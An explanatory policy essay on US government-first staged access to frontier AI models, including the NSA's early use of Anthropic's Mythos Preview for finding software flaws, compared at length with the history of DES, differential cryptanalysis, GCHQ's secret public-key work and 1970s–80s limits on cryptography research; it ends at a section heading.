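# What government-first staged access to frontier AI models does to safety and security

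## What government-first access means and why cryptography is the comparison

Government-first access means that state agencies receive an artificial intelligence (AI) model before anyone else outside the company that built it. It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at the time. The United States has sought such access since June 2026. Its policy centres on the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and networks and also helps protect the government's classified systems.

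The policy follows a change in what AI models can do to software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April announcement of an unreleased model named Claude Mythos Preview, said AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for exceptional security. The flaw would have let anyone able to connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using the model, well before the public could. Does this kind of early access make everyone else's computers safer or more exposed?

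### The basic terms

The OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day until Anthropic reported it, meaning that the software's maker did not know about it and so had not issued a patch, which is corrected code sent to users. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to break into or damage a system. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and Mythos Preview could do both. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

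People who find a flaw and want it repaired usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first and publish after a set time or once a patch is out. Anthropic did this with the flaws it found. For flaws still awaiting a patch, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details that doesn't reveal them but lets the company prove later that it knew of the flaw in April. Flaws remain dangerous after publication because a patch protects only the users who install it, and attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong.

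Staged release means giving a model to successive groups of users instead of to everyone at once. OpenAI used the phrase in 2019 for GPT-2, an early text-writing model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. In government-first access, government agencies are the first group. Trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use a model before its general release, usually come next. The head start is the time between the first group's access to a capability and an adversary's access to the same or an equal one.

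### Testing, using and choosing

When officials speak of "access", they can mean at least three different powers. The first is to test a model before others get it and judge what it can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, does this kind of work. The second is to be first to use the model for an agency's own missions, as the NSA did experimentally with Mythos. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relates that officials told the New York Times the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating the model's ability to find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The third is to decide who gets access next. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating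 which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Each power can exist without the others. A published statute lets the European Union's AI Office demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the office has no say in who a company's early customers are. US agencies had no priority in using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which they got through an approved government service only after the public had it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), combines all three powers in one section. It provides for a classified test of cyber ability that identifies "covered frontier models", voluntary access for the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and a government role in selecting those partners.

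In practice, "access" is used loosely. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One pointed out that this could mean using a model on a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security tests. One power also tends to lead to another. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that once an agency sees models first and has weeks to consider them, its officials can delay a release by running the tests slowly or waiting until after the weekend to return a call. This is a forecast, but it is hard to rule out because such delays require neither a new law nor bad faith.

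### Four effects

The most important issue is whether flaws are disclosed. An agency with early use of a flaw-finding model will accumulate zero-days. If it reports them, the patches protect everyone who installs them, including people who never use the model. If it keeps them for espionage or attack, every user of the software remains vulnerable to anyone else who finds the same flaws. Security officials call this choice an equities decision. The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on the rediscovery rate, which is the share of secretly held flaws that someone else finds independently within a year. AI should raise that rate by making flaws cheaper to find.

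Government-first access could increase or reduce outside scrutiny. A government tester adds a skilled examiner who knows things the company does not, but restricting access keeps other examiners out. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economist's study of Project Glasswing, provides some evidence on the second point. Through Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of mostly large US firms, but not to independent researchers, who earn bounties for flaws they report. After the programme began, researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. This shift helps neglected software but leaves the participating firms' products more dependent on in-house checking.

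Capability concealment means hiding what one can do, whether a state hides it from the public or a company hides it from the state. Some concealment protects people. Merve Hickok, an AI policy researcher and critic of the US order, grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But concealment also prevents defenders without access to the results from judging how urgent their own repairs are. In June, Defense One (2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner's account of a remark by the NSA's director that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". A bank's security chief would want to know which defences failed, but Warner's one-line account doesn't include that. Companies may also gain a motive to conceal, since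 a developer whose model scores just under the threshold avoids the wait.

Effects on the incentives of companies and rival states take the longest to appear. A predictable process could reward developers for careful security, but it could also make official favour commercially valuable. Partner status may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, suggests focusing more on the power the voluntary scheme gives industry and the White House together than on the limits it puts on industry. RUSI expects countries left out of the scheme to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese.

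### The case for going first

The argument for giving defenders priority is that a model that can find a given flaw will find it for anyone who asks, so defenders should be able to ask before attackers can. Matthew Ferren describes the US order as an attempt to create a window of opportunity in which defenders can use the capability and release patches before adversaries get it. His analysis is part of *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a two-part commentary by Ferren and Nguyen published by the Council on Foreign Relations. A year earlier, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) made a more general argument that developers should actively equip defenders as well as restrict misuse. Developers would do so under one of three regimes: promote access, manage access, or deny by default. The more capable the model, the more mature a defender must normally be to get it.

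Mosk's study is the best measurement so far of whether this works. It compares the Glasswing firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm per month, and took no longer to fix what they disclosed. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and if disclosures double while that number stays level, the exploited share halves by arithmetic alone. The study therefore shows a real gain in repair with no rise in exploited flaws, but it does not show a fall in them. Anthropic also chose the participants, many of whom were fixing their own products. The study is good evidence for giving defenders access first, but weaker evidence for giving it to an intelligence agency first.

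An agency would mainly add threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of who is attacking which systems and how. In February 2026 the NSA (2026) joined Australian and other agencies in issuing an alert about attacks on certain Cisco network devices, along with a guide to hunting for the intruders. An agency with that kind of knowledge could point a model at the software attackers are closest to breaking. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-contributor, adds that the government cannot assess frontier capabilities because only the companies that build them can see them.

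Delaying wider release has some value of its own because it keeps a new model away from criminals while testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards against helping with dangerous requests. Even the strongest advocates want the first group to be small. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) would limit early access to vetted teams in agencies with cyber, intelligence, defence and infrastructure missions, because both the unreleased model and the list of flaws it finds are worth stealing.

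### The case against

Ferren concedes that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. School districts and water plants patch late or not at all, so a month's warning does little for an operator that needs a year to patch. Basic security lapses also endanger many of them more than any flaw that AI might discover. After reading Anthropic's progress report, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the company was asking outsiders to take its data on trust (Schneier, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Mosk's finding on repair times does not fully address his complaint, because the study covers only flaws that vendors had disclosed and omits any still waiting in a queue.

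The head start may also be short. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that experts soon realized other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would shortly have capabilities similar to those of Mythos. If the head start is a few months, the delay also affects defenders who lack early access. A hospital in that position waits as long as criminals do, and may be slower to act once it gets access.

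The deeper objection is to the power the US order gives the NSA's director, who both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider is in a position to catch an error, and that there are no published criteria for trusted partners. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine the record. The agency's two missions also conflict, because once it reports a flaw for repair, it can no longer use it. Officials who consider each secret separately may think it worth keeping, but the risk falls on millions of users who have no part in the discussion.

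Both camps largely accept that defenders should have strong models early. They disagree about how long the advantage lasts, what share of the flaws an agency would pass on, and whether outsiders could tell if it withheld them. The answers depend on how institutions behave over years, and the AI arrangement is six months old.

### Why cryptography is the nearest long record

Cryptography offers about half a century of evidence, beginning with the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a computer, the key is a string of bits, and each bit added to its length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try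 every 56-bit key. Key length therefore determines how much computing power someone needs to read a message by trying every key. A well-chosen middle length stops a business competitor but not an agency with rooms full of computers.

Older ciphers require both sides to share a secret key in advance. In public-key encryption, each person instead has two mathematically linked keys. They publish one, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keep the other secret, because only it can unscramble those messages. This lets two strangers communicate privately without first meeting to exchange a key.

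Cryptography resembles AI first in having both beneficial and harmful uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for the US government by a committee of outside experts, called cryptography "inherently dual-use". A cipher that protects a company's trade secrets will protect a terrorist's plans equally well. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes Executive Order 14409 as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

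The NSA is also the institution involved in both cases. It made codes as well as breaking them, and its present director's jobs still span attack and defence. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Joshua Rudd, then the nominee, discussed serving as NSA director, commander of the military's Cyber Command, and National Manager, the official responsible for protecting national security systems.

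The government once had what the National Research Council called a "relative monopoly" on cryptographic expertise, but by 1996 private researchers had built considerable expertise of their own on open, published science. The Council's committee still wanted to keep some export controls, partly to "buy time" for the security agencies to adapt, which is also the argument for giving governments a head start with AI models. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and had seen classified material, and those thirteen concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy reasonably without it. That conclusion does not automatically carry over to AI.

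Two differences limit the comparison. First, a frontier model is a general tool, whereas a cipher does one job. Mosk notes that Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, not from training specifically for that task. Withholding such a model also denies people its help with medicine and ordinary programming. Second, a developer can instead release a model with safeguards that block hacking requests, while a cipher has no equivalent way to exclude criminals.

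AI also differs from cryptography in where it runs. Anyone can program a published cipher on their own computer, while the leading closed models run on their companies' servers, where the company can monitor use and cut it off. Leicht concludes that states can keep control of AI in a way they never could with cryptography. Government agencies depend on the companies too, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, when the administration's own export controls made Anthropic withdraw it. Open-weight models remove most of this difference, because no one can recall the parameters once people have copies, and the model spreads much as a published cipher did.

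## What the NSA knew about the Data Encryption Standard, 1970 to 1998

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) grew out of work to secure cash machines. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure the messages between a cash dispenser and the bank's computer, according to the NSA's declassified history of the period. The IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed a cipher named Lucifer, and IBM set up a team under Walter Tuchman to adapt it for banks. The mathematician Don Coppersmith, a member of that team, later described the sort of theft they had in mind, in which a thief taps the line, records the message that authorises a withdrawal, and sends copies of it until the machine is empty (Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*).

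The US government also wanted a cipher, to protect its unclassified data. The National Bureau of Standards, which set computing standards for federal agencies, asked for proposals in 1973 and received little of use. IBM submitted its cipher in response to a second request in August 1974, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, published by NIST, the bureau's successor. The bureau published the design for comment in March 1975 and made it the federal standard in 1977.

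The NSA was involved well before publication. It had agreed to judge the proposals and to design a cipher itself if none was good enough. It had already started designing one when it learned of Tuchman's work. It then gave Tuchman a security clearance and joined his effort.

Some people at the agency did not want to help, because a good public cipher could spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the NSA hoped to read. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of US officials and defence contractors, and the people who put protection first won the argument. The agency then considered whether it could limit the damage with a cipher that only someone with a very large budget could break, and only by searching through all the possible keys. The NSA helped IBM strengthen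 the cipher's substitution tables, or S-boxes. It also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

Outsiders had a complete description of the cipher but no explanation of why the S-boxes held the numbers they did. In September 1976 the bureau invited experts to examine the mathematics, at a meeting that Branstad, Gait and Katzke described in *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*. The participants thought the design sound but complained that they couldn't assess it fully while IBM withheld its design criteria. IBM answered that the NSA's tests had turned up something sensitive and that the agency had asked it not to discuss the matter. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) records that exchange. Many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness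 that would let the NSA read DES messages at will.

### How the secret attack works

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, splitting each block into two halves and scrambling them over 16 rounds. In each round, one half passes through a function and the result changes the other half. The function first expands the 32 bits of the half-block to 48 and combines them with 48 bits of the key using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. The resulting 48 bits then go into eight S-boxes, lookup tables that each turn a six-bit input into a four-bit output. Without the S-boxes, DES would be a set of linear equations that an attacker could solve for the key.

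An attacker who follows one message through the rounds immediately loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this by tracking only where two messages differ. The key flips the same bits in both, so the difference between them reaches the S-box unchanged, whatever the key. The output difference depends on the S-box's table, and some output differences are much more common than others.

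Biham (2014), in *Differential Cryptanalysis*, a set of lecture slides, lists the S-box inputs behind certain combinations of differences. Two of Biham's entries are enough to recover six bits of a key from the first S-box. Suppose the attacker knows which message bits enter the box and how the two outputs differ:

| Message bits in the pair | Difference going in | Difference coming out | S-box inputs that produce it | Key bits that fit |
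|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 and 000001 | 000001 | 1111 | 011110, 011111, 101010, 101011 | 011110, 011111, 101010, 101011 |
| 101101 and 100100 | 001001 | 0001 | 110011, 111010 | 011110, 010111 |

In the top row, the table turns 011110 into 0111 and 011111 into 1000, which differ in all four places. Only one other pair of inputs that differ in just the last bit gives outputs that differ in all four places. One of the messages was all zeros, so the input to the box was the key itself, and only four of the 64 possible values for the key bits remain. In the bottom row, the attacker XORs each possible input with the message bits, 101101, which leaves two candidates. Only 011110 is a candidate in both rows, so those are the key bits.

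An attacker on the full cipher sees only what goes in at the start and what comes out after round 16, and has to guess the output differences in between. The attacker picks a starting difference that is likely to develop in a predictable way, then enciphers huge numbers of message pairs with that difference until one pair behaves as predicted. The best pattern against DES disturbs three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. If each of the three boxes gives the same output for both messages, there is no difference going into the next round, and the pattern passes through that round with certainty. Coppersmith gives the chances for the three boxes as 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, so the chance of all three matching is about 1 in 234.

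The pattern has to hold for 12 rounds, six of which involve the S-boxes. 234 to the sixth power is about 160 trillion, roughly the number of messages the attack requires.

### Known by 1974, published in 1990

IBM's designers knew all this by 1974. They called it the "T attack", and Coppersmith's article lists the rules they adopted to weaken it. For any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs could share an output difference, which limited the attacker's chances to one in four for each S-box. If two inputs differed in one bit, the outputs had to differ in at least two, so that small differences would spread. Another rule covered the three-box pattern, and the designers arranged the boxes to make it as unlikely as they could. If all three boxes had instead reached the one-in-four limit, then by the same arithmetic the attack would have needed about 69 billion messages,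 some 2,400 times fewer.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret. Anyone who studied them could have worked out the attack, which was effective against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

Coppersmith was defending his own work and says he has strong opinions about it, but there is good evidence for his account. IBM told the bureau's experts in the 1970s that the NSA wanted something kept quiet, long before either had a reputation to protect from this attack. Anyone can also check the published S-boxes against the rules, and by 1976 a group including the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman had worked out several of the rules without knowing what they were for. Coppersmith writes only about what IBM knew, and it is less clear when the NSA learned of the attack or whether it taught IBM anything.

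Public researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and in 1990 Sean Murphy showed how to break the same version with only 20 chosen messages. That July, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir (1990), set out the general method. It could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every key for any version with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than full DES.

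Biham and Shamir dealt with the last round two years later in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*. They showed how to discard more than 99.9% of the collected ciphertexts immediately, leaving a modest amount of computing. Collecting the ciphertexts is the hard part, because the attacker must choose the messages and get the victim's own machine to encipher them. A machine handling a million blocks a second would take about five years. Coppersmith reasonably objects to comparing the number of messages with the number of keys in a search, since an attacker can search keys on their own equipment.

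The NSA's secret help therefore benefited banks, which had used DES for more than a decade when the attack became public and didn't have to replace it in a hurry. But keeping the attack secret protected only the cipher that the NSA had helped with. Everyone else, including FEAL's designers, had to design ciphers without knowing about one of the main ways to break them. The secrecy also meant that for 13 years after the 1977 standard, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the NSA had strengthened the tables or sabotaged them. Outsiders face much the same difficulty today with the classified test under Executive Order 14409.

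The secret testing also did not catch everything. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which looks for places where an S-box behaves almost like a simple XOR of its inputs. In a perfectly balanced S-box, the XOR of any chosen output bits would match the XOR of any chosen input bits for 32 of the 64 inputs. In DES's fifth S-box, the XOR of all four output bits matches the second input bit for only 12. A bias like that leaks a little information about the key with each message, and an attacker with enough messages can combine it.

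By Coppersmith's figures, Matsui's attack required about a tenth as much text as Biham and Shamir's, and the attacker didn't have to choose it. IBM had checked each output bit separately for this kind of bias. As far as Coppersmith could remember, it had not checked combinations of output bits, where the fifth box is weak. The NSA may not have known about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it may have known and not told IBM. The attack was still impractical against DES because collecting the text was harder than searching for the key.

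### The 56-bit key

Key search was the real problem, and outsiders noticed it immediately. Whitfield Diffie, then working with Hellman at Stanford, heard in 1974 that an IBM cipher was about to become the standard. He reasoned that the NSA wouldn't want to endorse a cipher it couldn't read, but would be badly embarrassed if caught endorsing a weak one. When the design came out in March 1975, he thought he saw the NSA's solution, a cipher that might be sound but had a somewhat small number of keys (Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*). The NSA's own history, written for internal readers, later confirmed his reasoning almost exactly.

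Diffie first estimated that a machine to break DES in a week would cost $650 million. By the time Diffie and Hellman (1977) published *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, the estimate had fallen to $20 million for a machine that would take a day. Such a machine would have to test more than 800 billion keys a second. At that rate, it would find a 48-bit key, the length the NSA had asked for, in under six minutes, while a 64-bit key would take over eight months.

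Government experts were much less worried. Officials at the standards bureau said trying every key on their existing machines would take 17,000 years, which was true but hardly relevant to an opponent willing to build a new one. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants expected a purpose-built machine to take two to ten years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and then need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist thought that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

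The Senate Intelligence Committee published a short unclassified summary of its investigation in April 1978. It found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but hadn't tampered with the design. Most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for five to ten years. As far as anyone has since been able to show, the committee was right about tampering, but its wording on the key was generous to the NSA. It reported that IBM had made all the relevant decisions, whereas the NSA's history describes a negotiation in which the agency wanted an even shorter key and compromised with IBM.

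The estimate of five to ten years was also quite good, but users kept using DES after ten years. In 1987 the NSA proposed a more sophisticated replacement, and the banks, which had spent heavily on DES equipment, asked it to leave DES in place for the time being. By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, despite US export restrictions. Richard George, who sat on one of the NSA's evaluation teams in the 1970s, said in 2011 that the evaluators had never expected DES to last so long and so had made no provision for lengthening the key. He also denied that there was a back door. US banks and the government were going to use the cipher, he said, so "it had to be as good as advertised" (Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011)).

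Searching for a DES key kept getting cheaper. In 1993 Michael Wiener of the Canadian firm Bell-Northern Research designed a machine that would cost under a million dollars and find a key every three hours. Nobody built it, but in 1997 volunteers using computers across the internet won a prize for finding a key after five months. A second contest in early 1998 took 39 days. Diffie pointed out that borrowed computers are useless to a spy, who has to work in private.

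Officials could therefore argue that DES was still safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted to rebut claims that industry and foreign governments couldn't decrypt DES messages, or that decrypting each message would take several months and networks of computers costing millions of dollars. In July 1998 its machine, built from custom chips for well under $250,000, found a key in less than three days (EFF's *Cracking DES*). The group published the plans so that others could build one.

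It isn't publicly known whether the NSA ever built a similar machine. If Diffie and Hellman were roughly right about the cost, both the NSA and the Soviet Union could have afforded one about two decades before the EFF built its own. Relying on a cipher that only a rich agency could break was risky because the United States wasn't the only country with a rich agency, and the price of breaking the cipher fell every year. Anyone who had kept recordings of DES messages could read them once the machines became affordable. Diffie warned in 1998 that people would nevertheless keep using DES for a long time.

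Users could strengthen DES by encrypting three times with two different keys, which raises the number of possibilities from about 7 × 10¹⁶ to about 5 × 10³³. Some organisations were doing this by 1994. It worked because the underlying design was sound, so the NSA's help with the S-boxes partly made up for its pressure for a shorter key. But triple encryption takes three times the computation, and users had to know they needed it. A 64-bit key from the start would have multiplied the computation needed for a search by 256 for everyone's data, including that of users unaware of the controversy.

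### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

The British government also had a secret at the time, about protecting messages rather than breaking ciphers. James Ellis worked for the communications security arm of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to distribute and manage the vast number of secret keys they needed. Like everyone else, Ellis assumed that two people couldn't communicate securely without sharing a secret first.

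Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. It proposed that the person receiving a call take part in the encryption by adding noise to the line, which would drown out the speech for an eavesdropper. The recipient knew exactly what noise they had added, so they could subtract it. Ellis wondered one night in bed whether the same could work for written messages, and within minutes he had a proof that it was possible in principle. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he dates the resulting internal report to January 1970.

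Ellis's proof relied on lookup tables too large to build. Clifford Cocks, a colleague with a better grasp of number theory, found a practical version in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder.

With the toy primes 3 and 5, N is 15. If the message is 2, the sender calculates 2¹⁵, which is 32,768, divides it by 15, and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient, who knows the primes, can undo this one prime at a time. For the prime 5, the recipient cubes 8 to get 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. For the prime 3, 8 itself leaves a remainder of 2. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by either prime is 2, the original message. With primes of a hundred digits or more,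 an eavesdropper who has only N would have to find its factors, and no one knew how to do that in a reasonable time.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, later found a simple way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Each raises an agreed public number to a secret power, divides by a large public number, and sends the remainder to the other. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both end up with the same number, which an eavesdropper can't easily work out from the two numbers sent.

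Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976 and published a key exchange almost identical to Williamson's that November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman circulated the system now known as RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ said nothing for another 20 years. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), it released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after his death.

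The NSA's position is less clear. Its history dates the discovery of RSA "within the cryptologic community" to about five years before 1977, which may refer only to Cocks's work. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in 1977, claimed in a speech that it had found public-key methods in the early 1970s. No one has substantiated this claim, as the journalist Duncan Campbell wrote in a 1999 article, *Going to War over Prime Numbers*.

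Ellis argued for secrecy because, while most scientists gain by publishing, a cryptographer's work is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. That argument is good for a method of attack but weaker for a method of protection such as public-key encryption, which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Secrecy doesn't seem to have helped the military much either. The first military device to use public-key encryption, a secure telephone called the STU-III, appeared only in the mid-1980s, long after the academic work (Schneier on Security). When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" (*Crypto Wars*, The Irish Times).

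### How long the leads lasted

The dates of the internal reports and the public papers make it possible to measure how far ahead the closed community was:

| Method | Secret discovery | Publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | about 16 years |
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 6 years |
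| Encryption using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | a little over 3 years |
| Key exchange using secret powers | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper, longer by Ellis's account |

The last row is the least certain. Ellis says Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it down. But a journal received Diffie and Hellman's paper on June 3, 1976, two months before the date on Williamson's report, so judging by the documents alone, Diffie and Hellman may have been first.

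These figures are probably too neat. They cover only secrets that someone eventually admitted to, and agencies have little reason to reveal a method that still works. Whether linear cryptanalysis belongs in the table depends on what the NSA knew. On the other hand, a 16-year gap is long even for the 1970s and 1980s, probably partly because so few people outside the agencies were trying to break ciphers. Public-key encryption solved a problem that civilian computer users were starting to have, and academics found it much sooner.

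Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret also depended on IBM. Its designers knew of the attack as early as 1974 and kept quiet for two decades, including four years after others had published it. Alan Konheim, another member of the team, later wrote that IBM felt obliged to follow the US government's wishes (O'Reilly's *The EFS DES-Cracker*). The NSA could rely on one large firm with a cleared team to keep quiet, but it had much less influence over university researchers, who had no obligation to it and were about to start publishing in large numbers.

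## Voluntary government review of cryptography papers, 1977 to 1989

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the society and its speakers could face prosecution under arms export law for presenting papers on encryption. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer signed as an ordinary member and gave only his home address, but turned out to work for the NSA.

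The threat had some basis in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which listed cipher machines alongside weapons and also covered "technical data" about them. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, found that definition so broad that it was difficult to say what it left out. A wilful breach could bring two years in prison. Stanford's lawyers told one graduate student that the university would pay to defend a professor but might not pay to defend a student, so the student's adviser presented the paper. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had acted alone.

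In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional where they made private scientists get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The department did not publish this opinion, and researchers worried about the rules for almost two years without knowing about it, until a House subcommittee put it on the record in February 1980.

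### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials much firmer power, but only over patent applicants. The Patent Office screened every application against lists of sensitive subjects from the defence agencies. If an agency decided that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office had to order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate.

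Few inventors received a secrecy order. Patent officials testified in the committee's hearings, published as *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), that the office received 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979, showed 4,829 to the defence agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, and the other 43 covered unmarked applications.

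George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978. A foundation linked to the university had applied for a patent on his encryption device. About six months later, Davida learned that he could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed how it worked. Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received an order on a cheap voice scrambler they had planned to sell.

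Both cases caused an outcry, and officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), the foundation's patent counsel wrote that he had not used the official procedure to appeal Davida's order, and that university administrators had apparently got the order lifted through their own contacts.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, blamed middle managers for the Davida order, which was a mistake because the material had already appeared in print. He set up a higher-level committee to check future requests. Its members disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler, and Inman then personally approved the order on it, on the principle that "we should err on the side of national security". The committee could therefore catch a clear mistake but didn't help an inventor whose case was doubtful.

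Inman also pointed out that Davida would not have faced a secrecy order if he had published in an academic journal. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that private inventors therefore had to choose between publishing without a patent and applying for one at the risk of having their ideas confiscated.

### Inman's case for limits

Inman was the first NSA director to make his argument in public, in an interview with the journal *Science* in October 1978 and a speech the following January. One of his two main fears was that academics might rediscover methods the NSA was using to read foreign messages, and that the governments concerned would then improve their ciphers. The other was that academics might work out the principles behind America's own cipher equipment, which stayed in service for a very long time. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 some of it dated from soon after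 the Second World War, while the NSA was designing devices to last until 2030.

Inman said he couldn't go into detail without exposing secrets, so his audience had to trust him about the size of the danger. He was probably right that there was a danger. IBM was then keeping quiet about differential cryptanalysis, and an academic paper on it would have done the kind of damage he feared. But private companies also needed good ciphers. Banks were moving money by computer, and Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy about encryption could itself damage national security by leaving the economy open to sabotage.

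Inman's concern was "that the government has too little" power over private cryptography, while others thought it had too much, according to *Regulating Contested Reality*, an essay in Technology's Stories. He wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which lets officials classify nuclear weapons research even when private citizens do it. The NSA's history calls his proposed bill "dead on arrival", in a passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). Still, Inman accepted that halting private research would be a disservice to everyone, and that any limit on publication within the United States should be narrow.

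The agency could also influence cryptography research through grants. In his 1979 speech, Inman said the NSA commented only on the technical merits of cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research. In the summer of 1980, he wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the applicants talk to the NSA about funding. The applicants were Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two of the three inventors of RSA.

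Adleman refused the NSA's money, wondering what would happen if the agency later wanted to classify the work. The NSF funded him that December on condition that he report any result that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording. The delay was binding, but it applied only to people who took NSF money.

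### How the voluntary scheme worked

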